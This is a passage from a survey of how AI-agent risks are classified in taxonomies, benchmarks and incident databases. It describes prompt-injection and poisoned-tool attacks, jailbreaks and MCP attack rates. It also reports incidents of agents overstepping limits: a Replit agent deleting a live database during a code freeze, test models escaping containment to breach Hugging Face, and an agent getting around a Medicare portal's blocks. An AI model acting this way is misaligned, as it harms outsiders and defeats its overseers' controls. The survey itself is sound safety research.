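Microsoft's 2025 list already included resource exhaustion, poisoned memory and agents that exceed their instructions, so some later claims of novelty go too far. *Agents of Chaos* describes a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had email accounts, memory and control of a computer. They succeeded in 11 of the cases they documented. Agents disclosed medical records, wiped email servers and got stuck for nine days in loops that consumed resources. Nageswaran writes in *AI does not know what it doesn’t know* that nobody predicted these failures. It is more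 plausible that nobody foresaw the exact sequences of events.

Part of the disagreement comes from different comparisons. Microsoft calls a failure "existing" if other AI systems have it too. Cosgrove compares the risks of agents with those an organisation already had, and Shah and colleagues compare them with the risks of both ordinary software and simpler AI applications. Prompt injection is old by Microsoft's standard, since chatbots have it too, but conventional software has nothing quite like it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes a middle position, in which familiar weaknesses of language models combine with action over many steps. For example, a hallucination leads to a wrong tool call, and the result of that call misleads the agent in later steps.

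The more useful test for a new category is whether it would lead to a control that the old one wouldn't. "Excessive permissions" already calls for removing unnecessary access, so repeating it under a new name for agents adds little. But that category doesn't call for renewed approval when a tool's description changes, or for checking what a report reveals when the assistant combines several accounts. The failures these controls address deserve separate entries, even if the resulting loss of money or privacy is an old one.

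### How products shape the lists

A company's taxonomy partly reflects what the company builds and sells. Cisco used to separate prompt injection from jailbreaks, but experts often disagreed about which was which, and its detectors had to distinguish two categories that largely overlapped. Cisco merged them at the top level and kept finer distinctions below. This was probably sensible for a company that needs reliable detection. A regulator might have kept them separate at the top level, because it may care a great deal whether the user or a stranger supplied the malicious text.

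Microsoft has a commercial interest in both the risks of AI agents and the remedies for them. Windows Central's *New Microsoft guidance warns that “trusted” AI agents carry serious security* reports that the head of Microsoft's security business said frontier models "cannot be trusted", while the company promotes "Guardian Agents" that would supervise other agents. The revised taxonomy also recommends verified identities for agents, and Microsoft sells identity management. The advice may still be right. Microsoft can test products from the inside, which outside researchers usually can't, and its report that safeguards failed on deployed systems reflects poorly on a company that sells agents.

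Agreement between lists is weaker evidence when the same people helped write them. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 risks in agentic AI* says that the company's red team helped shape OWASP's agentic list, and presents Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, as a way to address those risks. A reader who finds goal hijacking or supply-chain compromise in both Microsoft's and OWASP's lists shouldn't count this as two independent discoveries.

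A taxonomy's intended customers also affect whom it covers. Google's entry for rogue actions names only "model consumers", the organisations that build products on a model, as able to reduce the risk, and doesn't mention plug-in providers. People outside the contract get even less attention. Microsoft's 2025 list of effects includes harm to users but has no specific entry for someone like Dana. Ghosh and colleagues include third parties in their definition of harm. But they use the term "user harm" for the case of an agent that sorts job applications and rejects people from a minority group, although the applicants never used the agent.

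## Taxonomies built for controlled experiments

Red teams change their attacks as they learn, which makes their findings hard to compare across products. A benchmark gives every agent the same tasks and scores the results by the same rules. It needs a taxonomy to determine which tasks to write and what counts as failing them, so a risk without a category usually goes untested.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) covers 11 categories of harm, including fraud, harassment and drugs, with ten tasks for each. One fraud task asks the agent to find a forger on the dark web and order a passport. The agent works with imitation tools that search, open web pages and send email. A program checks whether the agent called all three tools in the right order and wrote to the right address. A language model judges only whether the email asks for the passport. An agent that starts the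 task but does it badly gets partial credit, because some jailbreaks make a model comply but leave it unable to do the task well, which a count of refusals would miss.

This scoring rule would be useless for accidents. An assistant that deletes records its user wanted to archive may call the right tools in the right order and still fail. To test that case, researchers need to record what the user meant and check afterwards whether the records still exist.

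### Five early benchmarks

**ToolEmu** (Ruan and colleagues, 2023) covers accidents. In its test cases, a well-meaning user leaves something out of the request, and a language model simulates the tools by inventing plausible results. *Agent-SafetyBench* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) lists ToolEmu as having 144 cases and 36 environments. Simulation lets researchers test an agent with tools that nobody has built. But a language model also grades the runs, so an error by the simulator or the grader can look like an error by the agent. Andriushchenko and colleagues used fixed tools and detailed scoring rules to avoid this problem.

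InjecAgent (2024) has 1,054 cases of indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker tries either to harm the user directly or to steal private data. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) reports that tests of 30 agents found vulnerability rates of up to 47% when the attackers used stronger wording. Because 47% is the highest rate, it is a poor estimate for a typical agent.

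**AgentDojo** (2024) also tests injection, but it checks what happened in the simulated environment, such as whether money left an account. An agent that made the payment fails even if it claims to have ignored the malicious instruction. The benchmark pairs 97 ordinary tasks with attackers' goals to produce 629 security cases. Zhang and colleagues list 267 cases for the same benchmark, so published sizes aren't always comparable.

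**AgentHarm** tests how agents respond to users who openly ask for something harmful. It has 110 tasks, or 440 counting variants that remove details or add a hint about which tool to call first. Many models complied with malicious requests even without a jailbreak, and a jailbreak written for chatbots needed only small changes to work on agents. Each harmful task also has a harmless counterpart, which shows whether a model scored low because it refused or because it couldn't do the task.

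**Agent-SafetyBench** (2024) tried to cover all of this. Zhang and colleagues adapted 876 cases, mostly from older benchmarks, and generated 1,124 more with the help of language models. They gave each of eight risk categories 250 cases:

- leaking sensitive data
- loss of property, including important data
- spreading unsafe or false information
- physical harm
- breaking the law or ethical standards
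- making systems unavailable
- harmful or vulnerable code
- unsafe text produced without any tools

After examining 4,000 runs, the researchers drew up a separate list of ten failure modes. One is emailing "John" when the user knows several Johns. Another is failing to call a necessary tool, such as a fire alarm during a fire. A list of attacks or forbidden requests can easily leave out omissions like this.

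None of the 16 agents tested scored above 60% for safety, and adding warnings about the failure modes to the agents' instructions helped only a little. The agents used models from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The categories have dated less because the situations they describe still arise, such as a user having several friends called John.

| Test case | Early benchmarks that can represent it | Limits |
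|---|---|---|
| 1. Harmful request | AgentHarm, Agent-SafetyBench | AgentHarm's requests are openly malicious, while a false claim for a client dinner looks ordinary |
| 2. Misread request | ToolEmu, Agent-SafetyBench | A close fit |
| 3. Planted instruction | InjecAgent, AgentDojo, Agent-SafetyBench | A close fit |
| 4. Changed description | Agent-SafetyBench, in part | It covers agents that ignore known problems with a tool, but here the user had good reason to trust the tool |
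| 5. Combined disclosure | Agent-SafetyBench, in part | It has a category for the leak but no failure mode for combining harmless details |

### AgentDoG's three dimensions

In January 2026, Liu, Ren and colleagues published a taxonomy and a monitoring model in *AgentDoG*. The paper criticises earlier lists of risks as flat, meaning that they mix causes, such as prompt injection, with results, such as unauthorised access. It similarly objects to separate lists for safety and security, such as the nine safety risk types and six security risk types in the *AgentAuditor* (2025) benchmark, arguing that such lists overlap.

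AgentDoG instead asks three questions about every unsafe event: where the risk came from, how the agent went wrong and what harm resulted.

| Dimension | Categories |
|---|---|
| Risk source (8) | Malicious user instruction or jailbreak; direct prompt injection; indirect prompt injection; unreliable information; tool description injection; malicious tool execution; corrupted tool feedback; failures of the agent or model itself |
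| Failure mode (14) | Unconfirmed or over-privileged action; flawed planning or reasoning; incorrect tool parameters; choosing a malicious tool; using a tool in the wrong context; failing to check a tool's output; insecure interaction or execution; departing from a procedure or failing to act; wasteful execution; harmful or offensive content; instructions for harmful or illegal activity; malicious programs; unauthorised disclosure; inaccurate or misleading information |
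| Real-world harm (10) | Privacy; financial; security and system integrity; physical and health; psychological; reputational; information and society; public services and resources; fairness; functional harm, such as wasted resources and missed opportunities |

Third-party tools account for three of the eight sources, far more than in the general taxonomies. The 32 categories allow 1,120 combinations, so the list can describe a new mixture of cause and harm without new categories.

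The boundaries between categories are less clear than the table suggests. The introduction to *AgentDoG* calls unauthorised access a real-world harm, but a later passage calls it a type of agent behaviour. The paper also mentions ambiguous user instructions as a possible source of risk, but both of its categories for user input involve malicious instructions. The deleted records would therefore have to go under "failures of the agent or model itself", even if the user's request was the main cause.

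### The changed description under three labels

Test case 4 shows what the extra dimensions add. In this case, the plug-in's new description leads the assistant to attach unrelated files to expense claims.

- **Risk source:** tool description injection.
- **Failure mode:** incorrect tool parameters, because the assistant chose the right tool but attached files that did not belong in the claim.
- **Real-world harm:** privacy and confidentiality.

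A single label such as "tool poisoning" gives only the first of these. If the new description had led the assistant to delete old claims, the source label would be the same but the other two would differ. A company could then see that one kind of tampering had caused both a leak and a loss of data, and could find every leak, whatever its cause, by searching the third dimension.

AgentDoG's "tool description injection" also covers misleading specifications, so it can apply when an honest provider writes a bad description, a case that OWASP's agentic list handles poorly. But AgentDoG doesn't record that the description changed after the user approved it, and it has no field for the injured party.

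The middle label is the least certain. Another analyst could reasonably choose "unauthorised disclosure", because the files went to someone who shouldn't have them, or "choosing a malicious tool".

In *ATBench*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), whose team overlaps with AgentDoG's, measured this kind of disagreement. Three graduate students with research experience in agent safety independently labelled 50 unsafe runs. Their labels matched the final ones 84.7% of the time for source, 84.7% for harm and 67.3% for failure mode. Trained annotators can therefore tell the sources and harms apart fairly well, although annotators from outside the field would probably agree less.

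### Training a model to apply the categories

The AgentDoG team used its taxonomy to generate data for a guardrail model, which reads the record of an agent's run and judges whether the agent behaved safely. The record, called a trajectory, includes the agent's actions and what it observed after each one. The team's definition is:

unsafe trajectory ⟺ at least one step tᵢ is unsafe

To create a trajectory, the team's software picks one category from each dimension and decides whether the agent will resist the risk or fall for it. A planner then designs a task around tools selected from a pool of about 10,000 and chooses where the risk will appear. Language models write the user's request, the tools' results and the agent's replies. Automatic checks, including a review by another language model, rejected about 48% of the trajectories for problems such as broken tool calls and labels that didn't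 match the events.

This method produces examples of rare combinations that researchers might wait years to find in real logs. However, the script determines whether the agent succeeds or fails, so researchers can't use the data to estimate how often a real agent would make the same mistake.

The smallest AgentDoG model correctly classified 92.8% of a test set of 500 trajectories, compared with 90.0% for GPT-5.2. Llama Guard 3, a filter designed for conversations, caught only 6.8% of the unsafe ones. AgentDoG also identified the risk source in 82.0% of unsafe trajectories (compared with 41.6% for GPT-5.2), the harm in 58.4% (compared with 30.8%) and the failure mode in 32.4% (compared with 20.4%).

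These results make AgentDoG look somewhat better than it is. The test used tools absent from the training data, but the same process generated both datasets, so the model may have learned the style of the examples as well as the risks. On ASSE-Safety, a benchmark from another team, the same AgentDoG model scored 80.4% and a competing guardrail, ShieldAgent, scored 79.6%.

Li and colleagues expanded the test set to 1,000 harder trajectories, with longer records and risks that appear early but take effect several turns later. AgentDoG's accuracy fell sharply to 64.0%, below GPT-5.4's 73.7%, although it remained better at naming the source, failure mode and harm. Its scores imply that it flagged about 60% of the safe trajectories as unsafe. Many of those include a threat that the agent noticed and resisted, so the rate of false alarms might be lower in ordinary office work. A company would need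 to measure that rate before using the model to block actions.

AgentDoG also tries to trace an action to the text that prompted it. For an action *a*, it gives each step *i* a score:

Δᵢ = log P(*a* | steps 1 to *i*) − log P(*a* | steps 1 to *i* − 1)

A high score means that adding the step made the action much more likely. In one example, a user asks an agent to send 200 yuan to Zhang Wei. The user has three contacts with that name, and the agent guesses that he means a co-worker. AgentDoG ranked this guess among the three most important steps. The model it started from chose the message confirming the payment, which arrived afterwards.

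The example resembles the test case with the misread request, and an investigator would find the guess more useful than the confirmation. But the analysis used AgentDoG's own probabilities, so it shows which text made the action predictable to AgentDoG, and the agent that made the payment might have relied on something else. The researchers illustrate the method with three cases and don't report how often it finds the right step.

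### Adding categories for particular products

*Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the taxonomy to OpenClaw, a self-hosted assistant, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It keeps the three dimensions and adds categories within them.

Several of the additions for OpenClaw would suit an office assistant. "Skill / plugin supply-chain compromise" covers a poisoned update, so it fits the changed description better than the original list does. "Action scope overreach" covers an agent that deletes important folders after a vague request to clean up temporary files. Other new failure modes include bypassing approval and sending a message to the wrong recipient.

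"Cross-tool attack chaining" covers tool calls that are harmless individually but harmful together. This is hard to reconcile with the rule that an unsafe trajectory must contain an unsafe step, unless the judge considers earlier steps when evaluating each one. The category also nearly fits the report that revealed Dana's clinic visit, but its name suggests an attack, and the definition's example is an agent that reads sensitive data, forwards it and erases the traces.

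Yang and colleagues record excessive permissions and the lack of a way to undo an action as attributes of the situation rather than as categories, because they describe how somebody set up the system and may be present when nothing goes wrong. OWASP treats excessive permissions as a root cause. Both choices are defensible, since an investigator wants to know what started an event and a security team wants to know what to change before the next one. An attribute can serve both purposes if people fill it in.

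### Attacks through MCP

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations* (2026) reports an experiment called MCPBench, which compared attacks on agents that used MCP with attacks on agents that connected to tools in other ways. The experiment covered 847 scenarios and three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B.

| Attack | Success without MCP | Success with MCP |
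|---|---|---|
| Indirect injection | 31.2% | 47.8% |
| Manipulated tool response | 28.4% | 52.1% |
| Spread from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% |

The comparison is more informative than the rates, which depend on old models and particular configurations. MCP made the largest difference to attacks that spread between servers, which the report attributes to a lack of isolation and to trust passing from one server to the next. A developer who saw only the average increase of 27.3 percentage points wouldn't know to start with isolation.

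*Breaking the Protocol* (2026) reports a smaller increase, of 7 to 15 points, after running scenarios from InjecAgent, AgentDojo and Agent-SafetyBench through MCP. The earlier results came from different agents, so MCP may not explain all of the increase. The two sources may also describe overlapping experiments, in which case they don't independently confirm each other.

Other MCP benchmarks are narrower. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) tests poisoned tool descriptions, including ones meant to persuade an agent to skip confirmation before deleting something. It has 16 subcategories but only 32 test cases, so a difference in results between two subcategories could easily come from the wording of a few cases. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) judges attacks using recorded MCP messages and fixed checks, so an agent can't pass by giving a reassuring account of what it did.

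Headline rates from such tests need careful reading. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* cites a finding from MCPSecBench, a benchmark with 17 types of attack, that over 85% of attacks compromised at least one major platform. An attack would count toward that figure even if it worked on only one platform.

Li and colleagues report results by category for newer models, but they tested the models as judges of finished runs. GPT-5.4 correctly identified the source of the risk in 73.8% of cases where the user was malicious, but in almost none where a tool was secretly malicious. AgentDoG was correct in 24.0% of the malicious-tool cases. In one example of a poisoned tool description, all four models compared labelled the run unsafe, but most attributed the risk to the user or to unreliable information. A company that used such a model to classify its incidents would therefore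 probably undercount attacks by tool providers.

### From success rates to risks in use

An attack that works in a benchmark shows that the failure can happen under those conditions, but not how often it happens in real use, partly because researchers choose the mix of cases. Agent-SafetyBench has as many cases of physical harm as of leaked data, and its environments include fictional tools for cloning minds. About half of the runs in ATBench are unsafe by design.

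Kumar and colleagues went further and replaced scenarios that provoked no worrying response from a cautious GPT-4 agent. They then tested two agents, a restaurant receptionist and a stock adviser, each with four older models, and reported risk scores of up to 85% for manipulative or deceptive behaviour. The score is based on how many checklist items the agent violated, so it doesn't mean that 85% of attacks succeeded. Selecting scenarios this way is reasonable for finding weaknesses, but it makes the scores even less suitable as estimates of everyday risk.

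Tests that use harmless requests don't necessarily measure only accidents. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) gives computer-using agents 300 tasks with harmless instructions, but in 159 of them the danger comes from the environment, such as a phishing page or a deceptive pop-up. A low score across all 300 tasks could therefore mean that an agent is easy to trick, makes mistakes on its own, or both, unless the results for those 159 tasks are reported separately from the rest.

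Harm to outsiders is also difficult to measure this way. AgentDoG's categories for psychological and reputational harm could apply to Dana, but she is fictional in a synthetic run, so annotators can only record what they expect her to feel. The privacy category doesn't distinguish outsiders from the assistant's user, so a model could improve its overall score by protecting users better while treating outsiders as before.

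Slow effects are even harder to capture in these experiments. Trajectories in *ATBench* average nine turns, and even the delayed risks take effect within the same trajectory. A worker might check every expense claim an assistant handles, find no mistakes for six months and then stop checking. A nine-turn test can't show whether that happens, or what mistakes the assistant makes afterwards.

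## What incident records show

Incident records describe failures of AI assistants outside the situations that researchers design for benchmarks, and these failures often have an identifiable victim. But a failure gets into the records only if someone notices it, realises that an AI system was involved and makes it public. The details a database collects about each failure then determine what readers can learn from it.

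### What the general databases ask

The AI Incident Database groups news reports and company statements about one event into a single record. Its *Incident 1604*, for example, covers the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The record links to 12 reports, lists the developer, deployer, AI systems and organisations harmed, and includes dated notes by an editor. Editors also maintain AIAAIC, a collection of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. They record the type of risk and harm, the sector, the system and governance questions.

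The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards is mostly automatic. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that language models sort clusters of news articles into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. A model then uses three of the articles to write a summary and fill in the type of harm, the severity and the groups affected. The OECD doesn't independently verify what the articles claim.

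If an expenses assistant deleted a company's records, the incident could appear in all three collections. Readers would probably learn who lost the records, but perhaps not which tool the assistant called, what permissions it had or what prompted the deletion. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, compared the databases' documented fields and found that none required the tool, permissions or trigger to be recorded. The AI Incident Database came closest, with optional taxonomies that cover autonomy and the causes of failure. Optional fields help someone reading a single record, but they are a poor basis for counts because an empty field may only mean that nobody looked. The database's editors argue in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) that a collection's metadata limits how useful it is for preventing repeat incidents.

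The OECD monitor's first entry on the Hugging Face breach, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), lists economic and reputational harm to businesses by a system that performs planning. The same labels would fit a planning system whose bad forecast cost a company money. The summary mentions that the models escaped containment, but users can't filter the database by that.

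The monitor has at least six more entries about the same breach. One of them, the OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), combines it with events involving Meta and Anthropic. Another, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), adds a German programming site that the agents had filled with messages. Such repetition is likely because the software usually treats articles that appear more than four days after an event as a new event. Some later entries identify new victims, but counting entries would give at least seven incidents where the AI Incident Database has one.

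Merging databases adds to this problem. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) combines 9,705 news articles from the OECD, AIAAIC and MIT collections, which define harm and incident differently. A widely reported event can also account for several articles. This matters little for the study, which classifies how organisations responded to failures, but it would distort an estimate of how often failures happen.

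Much of what an investigator would want never becomes public. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that incident reporting relies largely on public data, which leaves out an agent's reasoning and browsing history. Developers can study failures of their own systems in more detail. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) uses session logs, working notes and code history to catalogue failures of four agent systems that a research group had built for climate and earth science. Few companies publish anything similar. In August 2026, more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, proposed a scheme that would require participants to disclose certain agent failures and keep detailed records of them, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

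### How the Agent Incident Registry works

Kumar and colleagues designed the Agent Incident Registry, published in September 2026, to make these facts about agents a standard part of each record. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, academic work, press reports and court records, and found 602 candidates. One curator judged 115 of these to be duplicates, and merging them left 487 records of events disclosed since 2022. The team set aside another 52 leads because it couldn't retrieve a source for them.

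Every record includes a quotation from a source. This requirement keeps out rumours, but a quotation proves only that the source made the claim. A record can describe one event, a campaign of attacks or a software vulnerability, so an attack on thousands of users counts the same as a flaw that a researcher reported before anyone exploited it.

The coding rules separate several questions:

- **How the event became public.** It may be an attack or attempt in real use, a failure that no adversary triggered, a vulnerability that someone reported responsibly, or a research demonstration.
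- **Whether harm was realised.** The answer is yes only if a real party suffered a consequence. An attack that researchers demonstrate on a live product doesn't count unless it affects someone.
- **Who acted.** The agent may have acted itself, someone may have attacked the AI system, or a person may have acted on its output. In a few records, the source only drew a response out of the system.
- **How independently the agent acted.** Coders judge this from the event and ignore the product's marketing.
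- **Where and how it began.** There are 12 kinds of system, such as browser agents and MCP servers, and eight kinds of trigger.

| How the event became public | Records | Realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in real use | 110 | 92 |
| No-adversary failure | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability disclosure | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

More than half the registry (285 records) consists of vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations, and only five of these involved actual harm. In one of the five, a demonstration ran code on the machines of 16 people who hadn't consented. A list that counted every disclosure as an incident would therefore consist mostly of cases where harm was possible but didn't occur.

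The 92 no-adversary failures are good evidence that accidents belong in a taxonomy. They don't show that 95% of accidents cause harm, because people have little reason to publicise harmless ones. Many of the 92 are also unlike anything an office assistant could do. The paper's breakdowns imply that 44 involved physical machines without generative AI, such as self-driving vehicles. In another 38, a generative system acted, and 34 of those caused harm.

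Even this registry contains almost nothing about permissions. It has a field for the agent's access to tools, but the value is unknown in all 487 records. The researchers couldn't analyse the agent's authority, or whether anyone could reverse the action, because too few sources described either. For 390 records, the sources didn't report whether a safeguard had worked. Design therefore only partly explains the gap in the general databases, since adding a field doesn't help if public reports leave out the answer.

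### Why 24% is not a failure rate

Kumar and colleagues base their main results on the 336 records in which a generative system acted. Harm occurred in 81 of these, or 24%. That figure is a share of recorded cases, not the probability that an agent, or an agent's failure, will cause harm.

The overall share of records involving harm, 81 of 336 (24%), combines two very different groups. Of the 94 records that describe attacks in real use or failures with no adversary, 78 (83%) involved harm. Of the 242 disclosures and demonstrations, three did. The overall share therefore depends mainly on how many records of each kind the registry contains. If the registry added another 100 harmless demonstrations, the share would fall to about 19% without any agent becoming safer.

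One research website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realised harm. Excluding that website raises the share of records with realised harm to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. Calculating an actual failure rate would require the total number of tasks that agents carried out, including those that went well, and no public source has that number.

The same problem affects comparisons within the registry. Harm occurred in 8% of the 83 records about assistants and 54% of the 59 about fully autonomous systems, but most of this difference disappears when only real attacks and accidents are counted. Seven of the records about assistants came from real attacks or accidents, and six of those involved harm. For fully autonomous systems, 33 did, and 30 of those involved harm. Autonomy may well increase risk, but these records can't show by how much.

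### Matching the registry to OWASP and InjecAgent

The team also matched the records to OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications. They marked 36 records as outside its scope, mainly failures of perception and planning in systems without generative AI. They gave each of the other 451 at least one OWASP code.

The mapping's complete coverage does not prove that the list includes everything agents do wrong. The researchers assigned many of the codes by rule, and 175 records have only codes of this kind. Some of the definitions are also very broad. Together, "Tool Misuse and Exploitation" and "Rogue Agents" cover most harmful actions, whether inside or outside an agent's authority. A code shows that an analyst could place the event under an entry, but not necessarily that the entry describes what went wrong. Kumar and colleagues similarly say that the complete coverage is not independent validation.

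The registry is more useful for finding what a benchmark leaves out. The researchers matched InjecAgent's prompt injection cases to three of the registry's 12 kinds of system: enterprise assistants (434 cases), browser agents (434) and coding agents (186). None of the cases tests a failure that happens without an adversary.

The figure of three depends partly on interpretation. InjecAgent runs its tests in one generic framework, so a literal reading would give one kind of system, but the researchers asked which products its simulated tools most resembled. InjecAgent is a benchmark for one type of attack, and it would be unfair to fault it for not testing accidents. The criticism applies to a company that treats a good InjecAgent score as evidence of general safety.

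That conclusion suits the researchers' employer, Anaconda, a software company that bought the AI security firm Enkrypt AI in August 2026 (Anaconda, 2026). The paper discloses as a conflict of interest that the company sells agent-security products. The live version of Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026) also classifies events by the company's own risk taxonomy.

Other researchers can easily check the InjecAgent result because the benchmark's design is public. The registry's labels are less certain. One curator made or settled the original labels, and a second person reviewed all 487 records while able to see those labels. Such a review can catch mistakes, but it doesn't measure whether two people labeling the records independently would agree. The team flagged 113 records in which it is debatable who acted.

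### Four events under three frameworks

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent. According to his posts, reported by Fortune (2025), during a freeze meant to prevent any changes, the agent deleted a live database with information on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

**Microsoft 365 Copilot, June 2025.** Researchers demonstrated that a crafted email could make Copilot disclose a user's data without the user clicking anything. The attack resembles the planted instruction in test case 3. Kumar and colleagues code it as only demonstrated, because nobody has documented harm to a customer, although a paper on the flaw called it a "real-world" exploit.

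**Medicare statistics portal, June 2026.** OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. When an Australian government portal refused it some information, the agent got around the blocks and reached non-public files. In an email quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI later told the agency that the agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

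**Hugging Face, July 2026.** OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models in a cybersecurity evaluation got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials.

The table uses one framework for the cause, one for the mechanism and one for the harm. The classifications follow a plain reading of each framework's definitions.

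| Event | MIT Causal Taxonomy | OWASP agentic list | OECD definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | AI, unintentional, after deployment | Rogue Agents or Tool Misuse | Incident: harm to property |
| Copilot | Human, intentional, after deployment | Agent Goal Hijack | Hazard |
| Medicare portal | AI, intentional, before deployment | Rogue Agents | Uncertain |
| Hugging Face | AI, intentional, before deployment | Rogue Agents, with at least two other entries | Incident: harm to property |

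The Copilot flaw is a hazard, which can be overlooked, but it is otherwise the easiest to classify, probably because security researchers found it and OWASP's list describes the kind of attack they look for.

The Replit deletion fits two OWASP entries because the agent was able to delete the database but had instructions not to change anything. It was tool misuse if the agent's authority depended only on its credentials, but "Rogue Agents" fits better if those instructions also limited its authority, because the agent then went outside its authorised scope. AIR 2024's category for unauthorised actions has the same ambiguity. The distinction matters because a company that relies on instructions to limit an agent needs to know how often agents disobey them.

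"Intentional" is an awkward label for the last two events. Nobody at OpenAI wanted either breach, but the agents hadn't misunderstood a word such as "archive" either. In the Hugging Face case, one agent described the attack in its recorded reasoning as "arguably unauthorized", and the attack continued. The MIT taxonomy can at least represent this combination, because it classifies actor and intent separately. It also places both events before deployment, a stage that many taxonomies associate with flaws in data or design. In these events, models that OpenAI hadn't released harmed outsiders.

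The Medicare case is hard to classify under the OECD's definitions because an incident requires actual harm, such as damage to property or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and the government was still reviewing whether the agent's actions had broken the law. Yet "hazard" seems an odd label because the agent had already entered a government system without permission.

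Classifications can also change as facts emerge. When Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, it knew that AI agents had carried it out but not which model they used or who was responsible. An analyst could reasonably have recorded the cause as a malicious human using AI. OpenAI acknowledged its part five days later, which changed the classification of the cause from human to AI.

The Australian account changed too. The government first described the agent's contact with three other public websites as apparently normal. Information Age reported that documents released in November indicate the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of those sites before it turned to the Medicare portal. A database that codes an event only once, in the week it becomes news, will keep the early version unless someone updates the entry.

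### Organisations that never agreed to be connected

Lemkin had chosen to use Replit, and Microsoft's customers had chosen Copilot. Hugging Face and Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare portal, had not chosen to use the AI systems involved in their incidents. OpenAI describes Hugging Face and Modal, a cloud company where its agents had got into a customer's application, as "unrelated third-party services". Services Australia offered health statistics to the public through its website, but this did not give anyone permission to look at its internal files.

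This differs from the test cases, in which the worker or her employer had connected every system the assistant used. A plug-in provider can publish rules for its tool, limit what a token permits and stop serving a client that misbehaves. The two harmed organisations had no integration to configure, so they depended on their own security and on OpenAI's controls, which they couldn't inspect. They also differ from Dana, whose information was already in systems the assistant had permission to read.

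None of the frameworks examined so far has a category specifically for this. Several cover part of it:

- OWASP's "Rogue Agents" describes the agent's behaviour well. But the same entry would apply if the agent had damaged only OpenAI's own systems.
- Cisco's two labels for the Hugging Face attack, "reward hacking" and "excessive agency", don't record whose systems the agents entered.
- AIR 2024's categories for attacks on other people's systems concern what users may request, and no user had requested these attacks.
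- The MIT repository's categories for malicious use of AI and for attacks on AI systems both fit the breaches poorly.
- Ghosh and colleagues at NVIDIA include third parties in their definition of harm, though without distinguishing someone whose data passes through a connected tool from an organisation whose systems an agent enters.

The incident databases do somewhat better because they record who was harmed. The AI Incident Database lists Hugging Face among the harmed parties, but not Modal's customer, which appears in the linked reports. The OECD's monitor gives the affected group only as "business", a label that would also apply to a company that had bought the product. Popchanovska and colleagues credit AIAAIC's taxonomy with capturing harm to people who never interacted with the system. None of these has a standard field for the harmed party's relationship to the system, with separate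 values for a user, a connected provider, a person whose data the agent read and an organisation with no connection.

Such a field would matter because outsiders may not know that anything has happened. Hugging Face detected its own breach, but Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered if the company hadn't reported it. The agent entered the portal on 18 June, and OpenAI's security team had documented this by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at an address for tip-offs from the public, and staff first saw the email the next day.

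Information Age also reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents. Those cases may vary widely in seriousness. They came to light largely because one company searched its own logs after a public scandal, so the number of outsiders recorded in public databases probably depends more on who has looked than on how often such incidents happen.

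These events may have limited relevance to assistants that use plug-ins, because both involved unreleased models under test, with weaker safeguards than a public product would have. Nobody has shown that released assistants break into websites at any meaningful rate. The Hugging Face incident is less relevant than the Medicare one, because its task was to exploit software, while the Medicare agent was looking up figures on health spending, a routine office request. The usual safeguards for integrations, such as reviewing permissions or approving a tool's description, wouldn't have covered the Medicare portal, because nobody had installed it as a tool. Limits on which sites an agent can reach, and on what it may do after a refusal, would have been more relevant.

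## What developers, workers and users report

Incident records miss failures that nobody noticed and harms that build up too slowly to make the news. People who build agents or work with them can fill some of these gaps, though each group sees only part of the problem. Four studies from 2026 draw on interviews with developers, workers' judgments of scenarios, public records of what users could do when an agent failed, and posts on Reddit.

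### What developers put first

For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who had built agents for users and had some experience reducing the agents' risks. Each developer chose the three principles, such as accountability or privacy, that most concerned them for their product, and rated the relevance of related risks from IBM's AI Risk Atlas. In an hour-long interview, they then ranked five of the relevant risks and traced the causes, consequences and safeguards for one.

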